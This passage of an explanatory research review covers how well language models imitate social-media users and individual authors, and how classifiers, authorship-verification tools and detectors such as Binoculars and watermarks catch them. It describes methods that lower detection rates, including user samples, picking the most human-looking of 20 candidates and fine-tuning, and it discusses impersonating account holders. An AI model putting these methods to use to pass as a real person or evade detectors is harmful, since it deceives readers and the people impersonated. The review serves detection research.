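They also measured how close each generated reply came in meaning to what the user had really written. A program turned both replies into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that lie in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions:

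$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a reply is about rust and one for how strongly it defends cast iron. The human reply about the nan's pan might be (4, 3), and the model's advice about drying and oiling might be (3, 4). Their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Another person might have replied "same, mine rusted every week so i gave it to my brother". That reply is also about rust but against cast iron, so it might be (4, −3), and its similarity to the first reply is (16 − 9) / 25, or 0.28. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without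 such clear meanings, but the calculation is the same.

Finally, the researchers looked for features that distinguished the models' replies from human ones. They trained a second classifier on measures a person could check, such as word count, emojis, average word length and a toxicity score. They also used Empath, a word-counting tool, to compare human and generated replies on 194 topics and emotions.

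### How often the classifier was right

In the standard setup, BERT distinguished human from generated replies with at least 85% accuracy for every model on every platform. Replies on X were the hardest to classify. An accuracy of 85% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.7 between the human and generated replies, so the models' replies were far from passing as human with this classifier.

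Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the models more convincing. They added one aid at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place:

| Aid | Change in the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of the user | None, or slightly up |
| Ten of the user's own replies | Down about 2–6 points |
| Relevant material from the user's earlier posts | Down about 2–10 points |
| Fine-tuning on users' replies | Varied, with large increases for some models |

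With the best combination for each model, accuracy usually fell by about ten points, leaving the base models between 75% and 85%.

The researchers also had each model write 20 candidate replies to every message. A separate classifier, which used only the checkable features, picked the one most likely to pass as human. This typically lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5–10 points, and by more than 15 in the best case, but accuracy never fell to 50%.

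The study's introduction and discussion give a detection rate of 70–80% without tying it to one setup. The range most likely describes replies from a model given samples of the user's writing, retrieved context and 20 attempts at each reply. In the standard setup, no detection rate was below 85%. Selecting among the attempts lowered detection by 5–10 points, which would bring the base models' 75–85% down to roughly 65–80%. People who quote 70–80% as the detection rate for AI replies in general are therefore probably quoting a result that depends on these improvements.

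Descriptions of the user had no effect, although a persona raised GPT-4.5's score in the three-party Turing test by 37 points. That persona gave the model a particular way of typing, and the judges in that test were people who associated slang with humans. Ten real replies show the model how someone writes, which it would otherwise have to work out from a summary of their interests and tone.

### Base models and assistants

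The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were harder to detect than the instruction-tuned models. Pagan and colleagues suggest that training a model as an assistant gives its writing regular patterns that a classifier can learn. Their comparison is limited because Llama 3.1 8B is the only model they tested in matching base and instruction-tuned versions. The two Mistral models come from different releases, and they tested only one Apertus model.

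Research on detectors supports the finding, though. In *SPADE* (2026), one detector separating human text from the output of three model families scored an average of 94.4 on the instruction-tuned versions and 77.6 on the base versions, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) compared eight variants of a model and found the base version hardest to detect. But its detector, which was trained on text from all eight, still classified the base model's test set with 97.33% accuracy. Base models' text may therefore be harder to detect than assistants' text without being close to human writing.

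The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no harder to detect than the smaller base models, and sometimes easier, so size alone doesn't guarantee realism. But this result comes from one large model in one family, and better models might still be harder to detect.

Whether fine-tuning helps or hurts seems to depend on the starting model. In Pagan and colleagues' results, the instruction-tuned models gained most from it, while several base models became easier to detect. Fine-tuning on real replies can replace the style of an AI assistant with that of a forum, but a base model has little of that assistant style to begin with. Fine-tuning also came last, after examples and context had already supplied much of the same information.

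Two studies in which fine-tuning worked well both started with an assistant. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, gave Qwen3 8B three earlier exchanges by an X user and had it answer a fourth post. They compared its replies before and after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, which took about 100 minutes on a single graphics card. A classifier then sorted texts into human, prompted and fine-tuned. These are the F1 scores from its best combination of features:

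| Source of the reply | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Guessing would score about 0.33, so the fine-tuned replies were still detectable, but the classifier confused them with human ones much more often. Dawkins and colleagues found a larger effect with GPT-4o. Classifiers trained for the task detected every tweet the ordinary model wrote from only a topic, and fine-tuning the model on real tweets cut the classifiers' accuracy by nearly 30 points.

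### Why tone gives models away

Examples of a user's writing made some clues to AI authorship less useful, but not others. On X, the number of hashtags and emojis was among the strongest clues in the standard setup but mattered much less in the best setups. Average word length became the strongest clue on all three platforms in those setups. Toxicity remained useful throughout, and it rose into the top three clues on X and Reddit.

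The ranking measures how much each feature contributes compared with the others, so toxicity could have moved up simply because the hashtags had stopped helping. Its rise doesn't mean the models became worse at matching human toxicity.

Emotional language was also hard to match. In the standard setup, the models differed from people on topics such as affection, optimism and positive emotion. Most of these differences disappeared in the best setups, but some models still differed from people in positive emotion on X and Bluesky, and in negative emotion on Reddit.

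Part of the reason is probably that assistants learn to be pleasant. Münker and colleagues found that Qwen3's prompted replies on X contained significantly more positive emotion than the human ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because toxicity helped distinguish AI replies from human ones for nearly all nine models, including the base models.

Anger may also be harder to learn from examples than formatting. Ten replies are enough to show that someone never uses hashtags, but they are much less likely to show which posts will make that person furious, because that depends on what they care about, what kind of day they have had and who they are arguing with. A model could match the user's average hostility and still write hostile replies to the wrong posts. The classifier for checkable features would miss that mistake because its only input is the reply, but any difference in average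 hostility would help it identify AI replies.

The topic counts may exaggerate how much harder Reddit is to imitate than X or Bluesky. Pagan and colleagues call a topic different when a statistical test finds a significant gap, and such tests can detect smaller gaps in larger samples. In the standard setup, the number of significant differences rose with the number of real replies sampled, from Bluesky (1,180) to X (5,000) to Reddit (9,840).

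A model that is hard to detect may still write about different things than people do. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models to detect in the standard setup, but they were also among those that differed from people on the most topics.

### The trade-off between style and meaning

Pagan and colleagues consider their most important finding to be a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the real person said. The setups that lowered BERT's accuracy also lowered the similarity to the user's real reply. To look at this more closely, they used the 20 candidates in a second way, picking the one closest in meaning to the real reply. The table gives the median cosine similarity, with a range where the study reports slightly different values for the same setup:

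| Setup | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.34–0.36 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best setup, no selection | 0.26–0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Best setup, most human-looking of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Best setup, closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Choosing replies for meaning greatly increased the similarity but did not reliably make them harder to detect. Replies chosen for looking most human were harder to detect, but their similarity was lower than in the standard setup. The researchers conclude that similarity in meaning and avoiding detection are competing goals in current models.

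The selection results don't support the strong conclusion that looking human and staying close in meaning are competing goals. If they were, selecting for one should have worsened the other. Picking the most human-looking candidate left similarity in meaning about the same as without selection, and slightly higher on Bluesky. Picking the candidate closest in meaning sometimes made replies harder to detect and often made little difference.

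The overlap between the two choices also suggests that, within a set of candidates, sounding human and matching the real reply are nearly unrelated. The two selection rules picked the same candidate in about 5–10% of cases. Unrelated rules choosing from 20 candidates would agree 5% of the time, and competing rules would agree less often. It is therefore difficult for an imitator to achieve both, but not because one comes at the expense of the other.

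Choosing for similarity in meaning also requires the real reply, which nobody imitating a user in a live discussion would have. And picking the best of 20 inevitably produces some increase.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence against a fixed trade-off. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B to fool an AI judge and another to cover the same points as the user's real reply. On both Reddit and chatbot conversations, the two versions' replies were about equally similar in content to the real ones, and both were closer than the starting model's. When the researchers tested the versions trained on chatbot conversations on a new kind of dialogue, the starting model scored 0.18 for similarity, the version trained to match content scored 0.31, and the version trained to seem human scored 0.32.

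Human readers of the Reddit replies picked the content-trained version over the real user's reply 52% of the time, about as often as they picked the version trained to seem human. Their choices also showed no conflict between training for content and seeming human.

### Is one real reply a fair target?

Selection can't explain the drop in similarity between the standard setup and the best one. Some of the drop may come from how cosine similarity treats a post that people could answer in several ways.

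Suppose half of the people who answer the cast-iron post defend the pan and half sympathise with the complaint, and their replies have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. A perfect imitation would split the same way, so it would match the real reply in half of all cases, for an average similarity of 0.5. A duller model that wrote the same noncommittal reply every time, with the embedding (1, 1), would have a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to either kind of human reply.

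The dull model scores higher, although a classifier could recognise its reply at once because no person writes it. If someone improved the dull model until it was a perfect imitation, the classifier's accuracy would fall from 100% to 50% and the similarity from 0.71 to 0.5. This would look exactly like a trade-off between style and meaning, even though nothing would be wrong with the final model.

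This may not be what happened with the real models, but the study cannot rule it out. Doing so would require measuring how similar two people's replies to the same post usually are, or two replies by the same person on different days. Without that baseline, a median of 0.16 on X could be a failure or close to the best anyone could do.

The people who replied also had context that the models lacked. They could see the rest of the discussion, and they knew the news and their own history with the other person. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that this missing context probably explains much of the low similarity.

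In *HumanLM* (2026), 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post, and researchers compared it with replies from three models that had a summary of the person's values and style. The replies from HumanLM, a model trained to work out a user's stance and emotions before writing, were the most similar in 41.4% of cases, where guessing would give a third. This design controls what the person has read, but it still treats the one reply they happened to write as the right answer.

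### HUSE and MAUVE

Two older measures don't need a single correct reply because they compare all of a model's writing with all of the human writing.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed HUSE in 2019. It is twice the error rate of a classifier that combines people's ratings with the language model's probabilities, like the one they used on news headlines. A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means it is always right.

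They tried it on a small model trained on 37.3 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies. When they set the model to favour likely words, accuracy was about 54% with people's ratings alone and about 75% with the probabilities as well, similar to the result for headlines. Without that setting, accuracy was about 72% either way, because the replies were varied but often visibly poor. Favouring likely words therefore made the replies more convincing to people but slightly easier for the full classifier to detect.

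HUSE needs the model's probabilities, which companies often keep private, and ratings from about 20 people per text. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) needs neither. It converts human and machine texts into embeddings, sorts them into several hundred clusters and compares how often texts from each source fall in each cluster. On the cast-iron forum, the clusters might include advice, complaints and jokes. A model that only gave good advice would score badly because it never joked or complained. A model would also score badly if it wrote nonsense that people don't write.

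A standard way to compare two such distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if one source never produces something that the other does. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each source with mixtures of the two, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the distributions match. On web text generated by GPT-2, its ranking of model settings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ranking of how human-like the text was. On news and stories, it also agreed closely with the accuracy of trained classifiers.

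Pagan and colleagues' BERT classifier belongs to the same tradition because it also learns about a model's writing as a whole. Its accuracy is easier to interpret than a MAUVE score, which depends on how the researcher scales it and forms the clusters. But a model whose replies are too alike can still score well with a classifier that reads one reply at a time, as it can with human judges. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore recommends using a classifier that compares two whole sets of replies and retraining it whenever the model changes.

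### A harsher judge than any reader

On X, for instance, BERT could draw on about 5,000 replies by the model it was judging, all labelled as machine-written, an advantage no forum user has. Readers in the Collective Turing Test saw only the threads and picked the human thread 61% of the time. A moderator's software would have BERT's advantage only if someone had already collected thousands of replies from the same model with the same prompt.

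A strict judge is reasonable for the study's purpose, because differences that no reader would notice in a simulation can still mislead researchers. The 75–85% result is therefore good evidence that the models write differently from people, though it does little to show that anyone on X would notice.

Some of the differences BERT detected may have come from the instructions given to the models. The researchers asked for one sentence but compared the results with human messages drawn at random, apparently without matching them for length. Word count was one of the main clues on Bluesky and Reddit, and the replies were hardest to detect on X, where people tend to write briefly anyway. A fairer comparison would match the length of each generated reply to that of the real one, as the Collective Turing Test did.

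### Stronger models in 2026

The models in this test were small even by the standards of November 2025, when the study came out. The closest work with stronger models is about chatbot conversations in which the model plays the human user.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received the goal of a real user and pursued it in conversation with an assistant. Another model then described how the user had behaved, for example how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers clustered these descriptions much as MAUVE clusters texts and measured how far apart the real and simulated users were. They also measured the distance between two groups of real users, the kind of human baseline that the study of social media replies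 lacks:

| Simulated user | Distance from real users, coding | Distance from real users, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Among the general-purpose models, the strongest came closest to real users but were still far from matching them. A simple classifier that saw only the descriptions of behaviour could tell real users from simulated ones with 91–99.6% accuracy, depending on the model, so the difference goes beyond spelling and word choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated programmers were too thankful and friendly, and rarely as terse as real ones.

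Model size had mixed effects here too. The larger Llama did slightly worse than the smaller one, but the Gemma models improved steadily with size. On coding, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate users did as well as GPT-5.4. In a preliminary experiment on writing, a base version of Qwen3.5-4B came closer to real users than its assistant version, which agrees with what Pagan and colleagues found on social media.

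A newer model can score well on writing style and still be easy to detect. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, playing users in conversations with an assistant, scored 3.92 out of 5 for similarity of writing style. A judge could still distinguish its conversations from human ones with about 92% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A 9-billion-parameter model trained to simulate users scored lower on style but was slightly harder to detect, at about 89%.

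None of these studies gave a frontier model ten of a user's own replies from X or Reddit and asked it to write the next one. Such examples helped the small models most, so the 2026 results may underestimate what GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 5 could do with them. Rerunning the 2025 test with current models, matched lengths and a second human reply to each post would show how much of the gap remains.

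## Imitating one ordinary person's writing

A generated reply can fit in on the cast-iron forum but sound nothing like the person whose username is on it. A stricter test is whether a friend of that person, or a program that compares the reply with their other posts, would conclude that they could have written it. In studies of models released up to early 2026, a few samples of someone's writing were rarely enough for a model to pass this test reliably. The best result in the newest comparison came from a model that had copied whole sentences from the samples.

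### Authorship verification

*Authorship verification* is the task of deciding whether a particular person wrote a disputed text, given other texts they are known to have written. *Authorship attribution* is the task of picking the most likely author from a list of candidates.

People who deliberately imitate someone's writing tend to copy the habits they have noticed. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a man who murdered his wife and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He knew that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell his writing from hers because he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

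Many verification programs use a *style embedding*, which places texts close together when they have the same author rather than similar meanings. One popular program, LUAR, was trained on posts by a huge number of Reddit users. Training adjusted its parameters to bring texts by the same user closer together and push texts by different users apart, without anyone specifying which features, such as semicolons, it should use.

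Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, is the usual measure of how far apart two texts are. Researchers need a threshold to decide from that distance whether the same person wrote both. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, found one by running LUAR on reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers, each cut to about 700 words. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The threshold that best separated the two kinds of pair was 0.265. By that threshold, a generated review that is 0.24 from the author's real reviews passes as that author's work, and one at 0.31 fails.

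The threshold also misclassifies some human writing. If the distances roughly follow bell curves, the reported averages and spread imply that about one human pair in ten falls on the wrong side, so a single pass is weak evidence.

### News, emails, forums and blogs

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, covering 400 writers across news articles, work emails, Reddit posts and personal blogs. The researchers had GPT-4.1 summarise a real text by each writer. They then gave a second model the summary and five other texts by the same writer, and asked it to write the text in that writer's style. They tested six models this way, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with about 40,000 texts per model. Four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

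Four kinds of judge assessed the results. Verification programs compared each generated text with the real one behind the summary. Attribution programs named the five likeliest authors from the whole list for that genre. A third program measured features such as word categories and sentence patterns, and GPTZero judged whether a human had written the text. The table gives the range across models for the first two:

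| Genre | Verified as the author's, five samples | Verified, no samples | Author in top five, five samples | Author in top five, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% | 87–93% | 84–88% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% | 56–62% | 27–29% |
| Reddit | 50–66% | 49–57% | 26–36% | 19% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% | 38–44% | 16–20% |

Wang, Tripto and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured genres but struggle in informal ones. That is plausible, because journalists share many conventions that a model has already learned, while bloggers are freer to write in their own way.

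The columns without samples make the news scores much less impressive. A model can't imitate a style it has never seen, yet the verification programs accepted 93–94% of the articles generated without samples as the journalist's own. Subject matter probably explains this, since each generated article covered the same story as the real article next to it, and the researchers note that the journalists wrote about distinct topics.

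A better measure of imitation is how much the five samples helped. In verification, they raised scores by 2–4 points for news, which had little room to improve, about 11 for email, 6–13 for Reddit and 7–11 for blogs. By that measure, blogs were about as easy to imitate as emails, and the low scores for blogs mostly reflect a low starting point. In attribution, the samples helped most with email (29–35 points), then blogs (20–25) and Reddit (7–16). Reddit posts seem hard to imitate, but the evidence for a general divide between formal and informal writing is weaker than it appears from the raw scores.

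Another experiment supports the explanation about subject matter. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey updated in September 2026, describes work by Malik and Awan in which a language model heavily rewrote texts before a program called LUAR tried to identify who wrote them. LUAR's accuracy fell by 66.5 points on blogs but didn't fall at all on Reuters articles by journalists who each covered a fixed beat. Rewriting presumably changed the journalists' style, but the program could still recognise them by their subjects.

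The programs could also give conflicting results. The verification programs accepted 95% of GPT-4o's news articles as the work of a particular journalist, while GPTZero classified fewer than one in a thousand as human. These results are compatible because the verification programs had been trained on human authors to measure the similarity between two texts. An article could resemble the journalist's writing and still resemble a machine's.

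Giving the models more samples made little difference. In a follow-up with between two and ten samples, verification and attribution scores hardly changed.

### Further away than a stranger

None of those scores shows how close an imitation comes to its target compared with other people's writing. *PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) makes that comparison. It used Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized open model, to write posts for 50 bloggers from the early 2000s. The model wrote five posts per blogger with each of four methods, for a total of 1,000. Every method gave the model a neutral summary of a real post. The first added nothing about the blogger, the second added five sample posts, and the third added a written description of the blogger's style. The fourth added sample posts, style measurements, and other bloggers' posts to steer away from.

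The table shows how similar LUAR found each set of five posts to five real posts by the target. These are similarities, so higher numbers mean closer texts:

| Posts compared with the blogger's own | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 |
| Generated, with sample posts | 0.508 |
| Generated, with a style description | 0.502 |
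| Generated, with samples, measurements and contrasts | 0.494 |
| Generated, with nothing about the blogger | 0.484 |

Even the best method produced posts that were less similar to the target blogger's posts than a random other blogger's were. The four methods performed so similarly that the differences between them could be due to chance.

The model's writing changed with the blogger it imitated. Two sets of generated posts were more alike when they imitated the same blogger (0.932) than when they imitated different ones (0.858), and LUAR scores could usually be used to distinguish the two cases. But generated posts were only slightly closer to their real target (0.497) than to the wrong blogger (0.459), and even imitations of different bloggers were much more like each other than like the real posts.

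Some of the gap may come from the task, since the generated posts were all two or three paragraphs on a set subject, while the real ones included lists of links and quoted poems. LUAR was also not trained on any machine-written text. Sawant repeated the test on a smaller scale with another 32-billion-parameter model, GLM-4, which also scored below the level of a random human. Neither model was near the frontier when the study came out in August 2026, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

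Sawant also had GLM-4 judge whether pairs of posts could be by the same person. It accepted 36% of the posts generated with contrasting examples, compared with 30% of the bloggers' own posts. Those imitations passed by the usual definition, but passing is weak evidence of a good imitation when the judge rejects 70% of an author's genuine posts.

The same judge also checked posts for a list of the blogger's typical traits. Posts written from a style description showed 54% of the traits, while the bloggers' real posts showed only 43%. Sawant attributes this to circularity, because one language model wrote the description and another wrote the checklist by much the same process. A model that follows the description will naturally do well on the checklist. The checklists were also unstable: when Sawant generated them again for ten bloggers, two lists for the same person overlapped by only 22%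 on average.

### Six newer models

Gupta and Ishihara tested six more capable models in December 2025 and January 2026. From the Amazon customers, they picked the 100 whose reviews were most consistent in style. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one of 600–900 words about a different kind of product. It did this four times per person, using two sets of sample reviews and two prompts, which produced 2,400 reviews across the six models. One prompt was short, and the other added guidance about style and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases.

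| Writer | Reviews that passed | Exact sentence matches with the samples | Closest phrase overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 690–743 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11–17 | 0.23–0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 2–38 | 0.09–0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2–3 | 0.15–0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 1–13 | 0.10–0.29 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34–47 | 0.28–0.29 |
| The real authors | 100% | 58 | 0.33 |

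The ranges cover the two prompts. The real authors scored 100% because the researchers kept only people whose reviews all fell within the threshold of one another. Gemini's 32.5% was far below that. Its reviews were 0.300 from the samples on average, between the typical distances for the same person and for two strangers. Claude's averaged 0.377, about the same as a stranger's, while those by GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek averaged between 0.449 and 0.490, further from the target than a stranger's would be. The same was true of the generated blog posts.

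These authors were also probably easier to imitate than the average customer, whose reviews vary more. For every model except DeepSeek, the more consistent a person's reviews were, the closer the imitations were. A distinctive style made no reliable difference.

### How copying looks like imitation

Gemini's lead looks much less impressive given how many sentences it reused. Across the 200 reviews produced by each prompt, it reused between three and four complete sentences per review. About 12 sentence matches per review were at least 70% identical. The real authors also repeated themselves, but with fewer than one such match per review.

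The last column of the table uses a *Jaccard score*, which divides the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share by the number of different sequences in both:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If a forum user wrote "dry it on the hob and it'll be fine" and a model writes "dry it on the stove and it'll be fine", each sentence has seven three-word sequences. The two sentences share four of their ten distinct sequences, so the score is 0.4 even though only one word has changed. Gupta and Ishihara took the highest score for each author and averaged these. Gemini's average of about 0.9 means that it reproduced at least one sentence almost word for word for nearly every author.

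Copying inflates a similarity score because a copied sentence brings the author's real vocabulary, punctuation and rhythm with it. A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the model's own prose has a similarity of *c* to the author's, and the model copies a share *s* of its text. If the embedding of the whole text is just a weighted average of its copied and original parts, the similarity becomes

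$$\frac{s+(1-s)c}{\sqrt{s^2+(1-s)^2+2s(1-s)c}}.$$

When *c* is 0.55, the distance between the model's prose and the author's is 0.45, about the same as GPT-5.2's. If the model copies 30% of its text, the distance falls to 0.24 and the review passes, even though the other 70% imitates the author no better than before.

Real embeddings combine the parts of a text in a more complicated way, so this doesn't prove that copying produced all of Gemini's passes. But there is some direct evidence that copying helped. Gemini's imitations came closer to the target when they shared more words with the samples, and no other model showed this pattern. Telling the models not to copy worked well on GPT-5.2 Pro and Grok but barely reduced Gemini's copying.

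Checking for copying requires the samples as well as the finished text. A researcher can compare the two sentence by sentence, then compare different texts by the real author in the same way to see how much repetition is normal. Removing the copied sentences and measuring the distance again would show how much of the likeness remains. The prompt also needs checking. The language-model judge attributed 22% of the posts to the blogger when Sawant's prompts contained a neutral summary of the real post, and 50% when they contained its first sentence instead, even though the model that wrote the posts had received no other sample of the blogger's writing.

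Copying is still a practical problem for anyone who has to verify authorship, because a forger doesn't care whether a message passes by imitating the person's style or by reusing their sentences. But a model that relies on reused sentences is of little use for writing something the person has never said, and anyone with access to the person's earlier messages could find the originals.

### People repeat themselves

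Every model except Gemini had less phrase overlap with the samples than the real authors had with their own reviews. People repeat their favourite phrases, and these models didn't repeat them often enough.

Zeng and Nini found something similar when they tested GPT-4o with six verification methods. They had the model rewrite a text to sound like a particular writer of emails, text messages or tweets, and the methods rejected most of the results. GPT-4o's versions had a more varied vocabulary than the target authors' own writing in all three genres. Two of the methods, including LUAR, rejected imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini suggest that these methods may be detecting machine writing by accident, which would also help explain why imitations score worse than other people's genuine texts.

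The methods' confidence was lowest for the emails and highest for the tweets. This may be further evidence that emails are easier to imitate, or the methods may have been bad at emails. LUAR's rejection rate for imitated emails was 69% higher, in relative terms, than its rate for genuine emails by the wrong person. Since no rate can exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of those genuine emails.

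### What a style embedding measures

LUAR works on other kinds of writing besides Reddit posts, but it needs enough text. Sawant measured how often it rated two texts by the same blogger as more alike than two by different bloggers. With single posts, which averaged about 200 words, it was right 76% of the time. With five posts from each person, it was right 96% of the time, about the same as Gupta and Ishihara found with much longer Amazon reviews.

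Topic is a harder problem. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) points out that a program trained on texts labelled by author can learn what people write about as well as how they write. For example, it could recognise someone who posts about cast iron every day by the word "skillet". According to Wang's survey, one of the paper's programs scored 0.79 at telling same-author pairs from different-author pairs on Reddit, where guessing would score 0.5. Its score fell to 0.58 when the different authors came from the same conversation and so were discussing the same thing.

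Training on pairs from the same conversation helps a program separate style from content, but only partly. When a text could be matched either to one in the same style or to one with the same content, the program with this training matched by style 42% of the time, compared with 24% for a program without it, so both matched by content more often.

LUAR has the same weakness. In *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, one version of LUAR scored 86.8 on easy verification problems and 61.1 on hard ones. These problems come from a yearly competition, and in its 2025 edition the easy documents covered varied topics while the hard ones covered a single topic. But *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) tested such programs in several ways and found that they also respond to style.

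The Amazon study largely avoids this problem. No customer in the collection reviewed two products in the same category, so the short distance between two reviews by the same person can't come from a shared product category. It could still reflect other things the person likes to mention, such as their children. The problem does affect the news results, because each generated article covered the same story as the real one.

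These programs can also make serious mistakes with imitations. Wang's survey cites an experiment on fan fiction in which up to 78% of targeted imitations misled one of them.

### Matching a community and matching a person

The imitations of extremist forums and the generated Reddit threads only had to look like something a member might write. Imitating one person is a different task, and success at either task doesn't guarantee success at the other.

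Suppose half the regulars on the cast-iron forum always write in lower case and the other half always use capitals. A model that chooses between the two at random for each reply will match the forum's mixture exactly, so no program that looks only at capitals in single replies could tell the model's writing from the regulars'. But the model will get any particular regular's habit wrong half the time, and the switching will look strange after a few replies under the same username.

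A person's style also changes with the setting, so there may be no single target to match. Wang's survey describes the linguist Jack Grieve's argument that programs recognise authors mainly by small differences in how each author handles the same kind of task. In Grieve's example, one columnist at a newspaper tended to tell stories, while another at the same paper tended to explain things. A model that had learned to imitate one columnist's articles might fail to imitate that columnist's text messages.

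Whether an imitator needs to match a community or a particular person depends on their goal. Someone arguing about politics from a new account has no earlier posts to match, so writing like the community is enough. Someone who takes over an established account, or writes to an employee in their manager's name, has to write like the person they are impersonating. Even then, the recipient probably won't run a verification program. Gupta and Ishihara warn that reviews that failed their test might still deceive ordinary readers, as Reddit replies by the trained version of Qwen3-8B did.

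Verification programs may be more useful for linking invented people to one another. In Sawant's study, generated posts imitating different bloggers had a similarity of 0.858, while real posts by the same blogger scored 0.756. The shared format probably accounts for some of this. But if the pattern holds on a forum, a verification program could attribute ten accounts run by one model to a single author, even if each account seemed like a plausible member.

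## Automatic detectors of machine-written comments

An authorship verification program needs other texts by the supposed author. A forum moderator has none for a new account and can only ask whether a machine wrote the reply. General detectors try to answer that question for any writer on any subject. As of 2026, the best commercial detectors make very few mistakes on passages of several hundred words that a popular chatbot wrote from a simple prompt, but most forum comments are much shorter.

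### How detectors work

To build a trained classifier, a developer collects labelled texts by people and by language models and trains a smaller model to tell them apart, as Pagan and colleagues did with BERT. The classifier can pick up any regular difference between the two sets, but it may miss text from a model that was not in its training data, as Grover did with fine-tuned GPT-2. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, therefore argue that developers have to retrain such detectors for each new language model.

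Other detectors need no labelled examples. They rely on the probability that a language model gives to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, after reading the tokens before it. Machine text tends to consist of tokens that another language model also finds likely. Some subjects are more predictable than others whoever writes about them, so a method called Fast-DetectGPT compares each text with what the scoring model expected:

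$$d=\frac{\sum_t (\log p_t-\mu_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the token at position $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that its log probability would have if the scoring model had chosen the token itself. Suppose the mean is −3 and the variance is 4 at every position, and a machine-written comment has an average log probability of −2.2 per token. With 25 tokens, it scores 25 × 0.8 / √100, or 2. A 100-token comment with the same average scores 4, so it is easier to detect.

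A method called Binoculars makes a similar correction by using two related language models. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors in June 2026. It describes GPTZero as relying on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies within the text, and it describes Pangram and Originality.ai as trained classifiers.

A *watermark* is a pattern that a model's provider adds to the model's output. In one scheme, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, and the model favours green ones. If half of all tokens would be green by chance, 17 green tokens in a 25-token comment are weak evidence of machine writing, because about 5% of human comments of that length would have at least that many. In a 100-token text, 68 or more green tokens would occur by chance in only about one text in 5,000. Watermarks can't identify text from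 a model whose operator doesn't use them.

### Why short comments are hard

All three methods add up small pieces of evidence, and a short comment contains few of them. A trained classifier has little chance to detect the words that chatbots use unusually often. One slang term or typo can greatly change a predictability score. A watermark depends on places where the model could have chosen several different words, and a reply like "same here" has hardly any.

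Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how much length matters. They took human encyclopedia articles, news stories and Amazon reviews, had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B write passages on the same topics, and cut everything to between 10 and 200 tokens. At each length they chose a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts. The table shows the share of machine texts caught by Binoculars and by log-likelihood, a simpler score that only averages how probable the tokens are. The last column shows what happened when Binoculars kept its 200-token threshold at every length:

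| Tokens | Binoculars, machine texts caught | Log-likelihood, machine texts caught | Binoculars, human texts flagged with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 4% | 29% |
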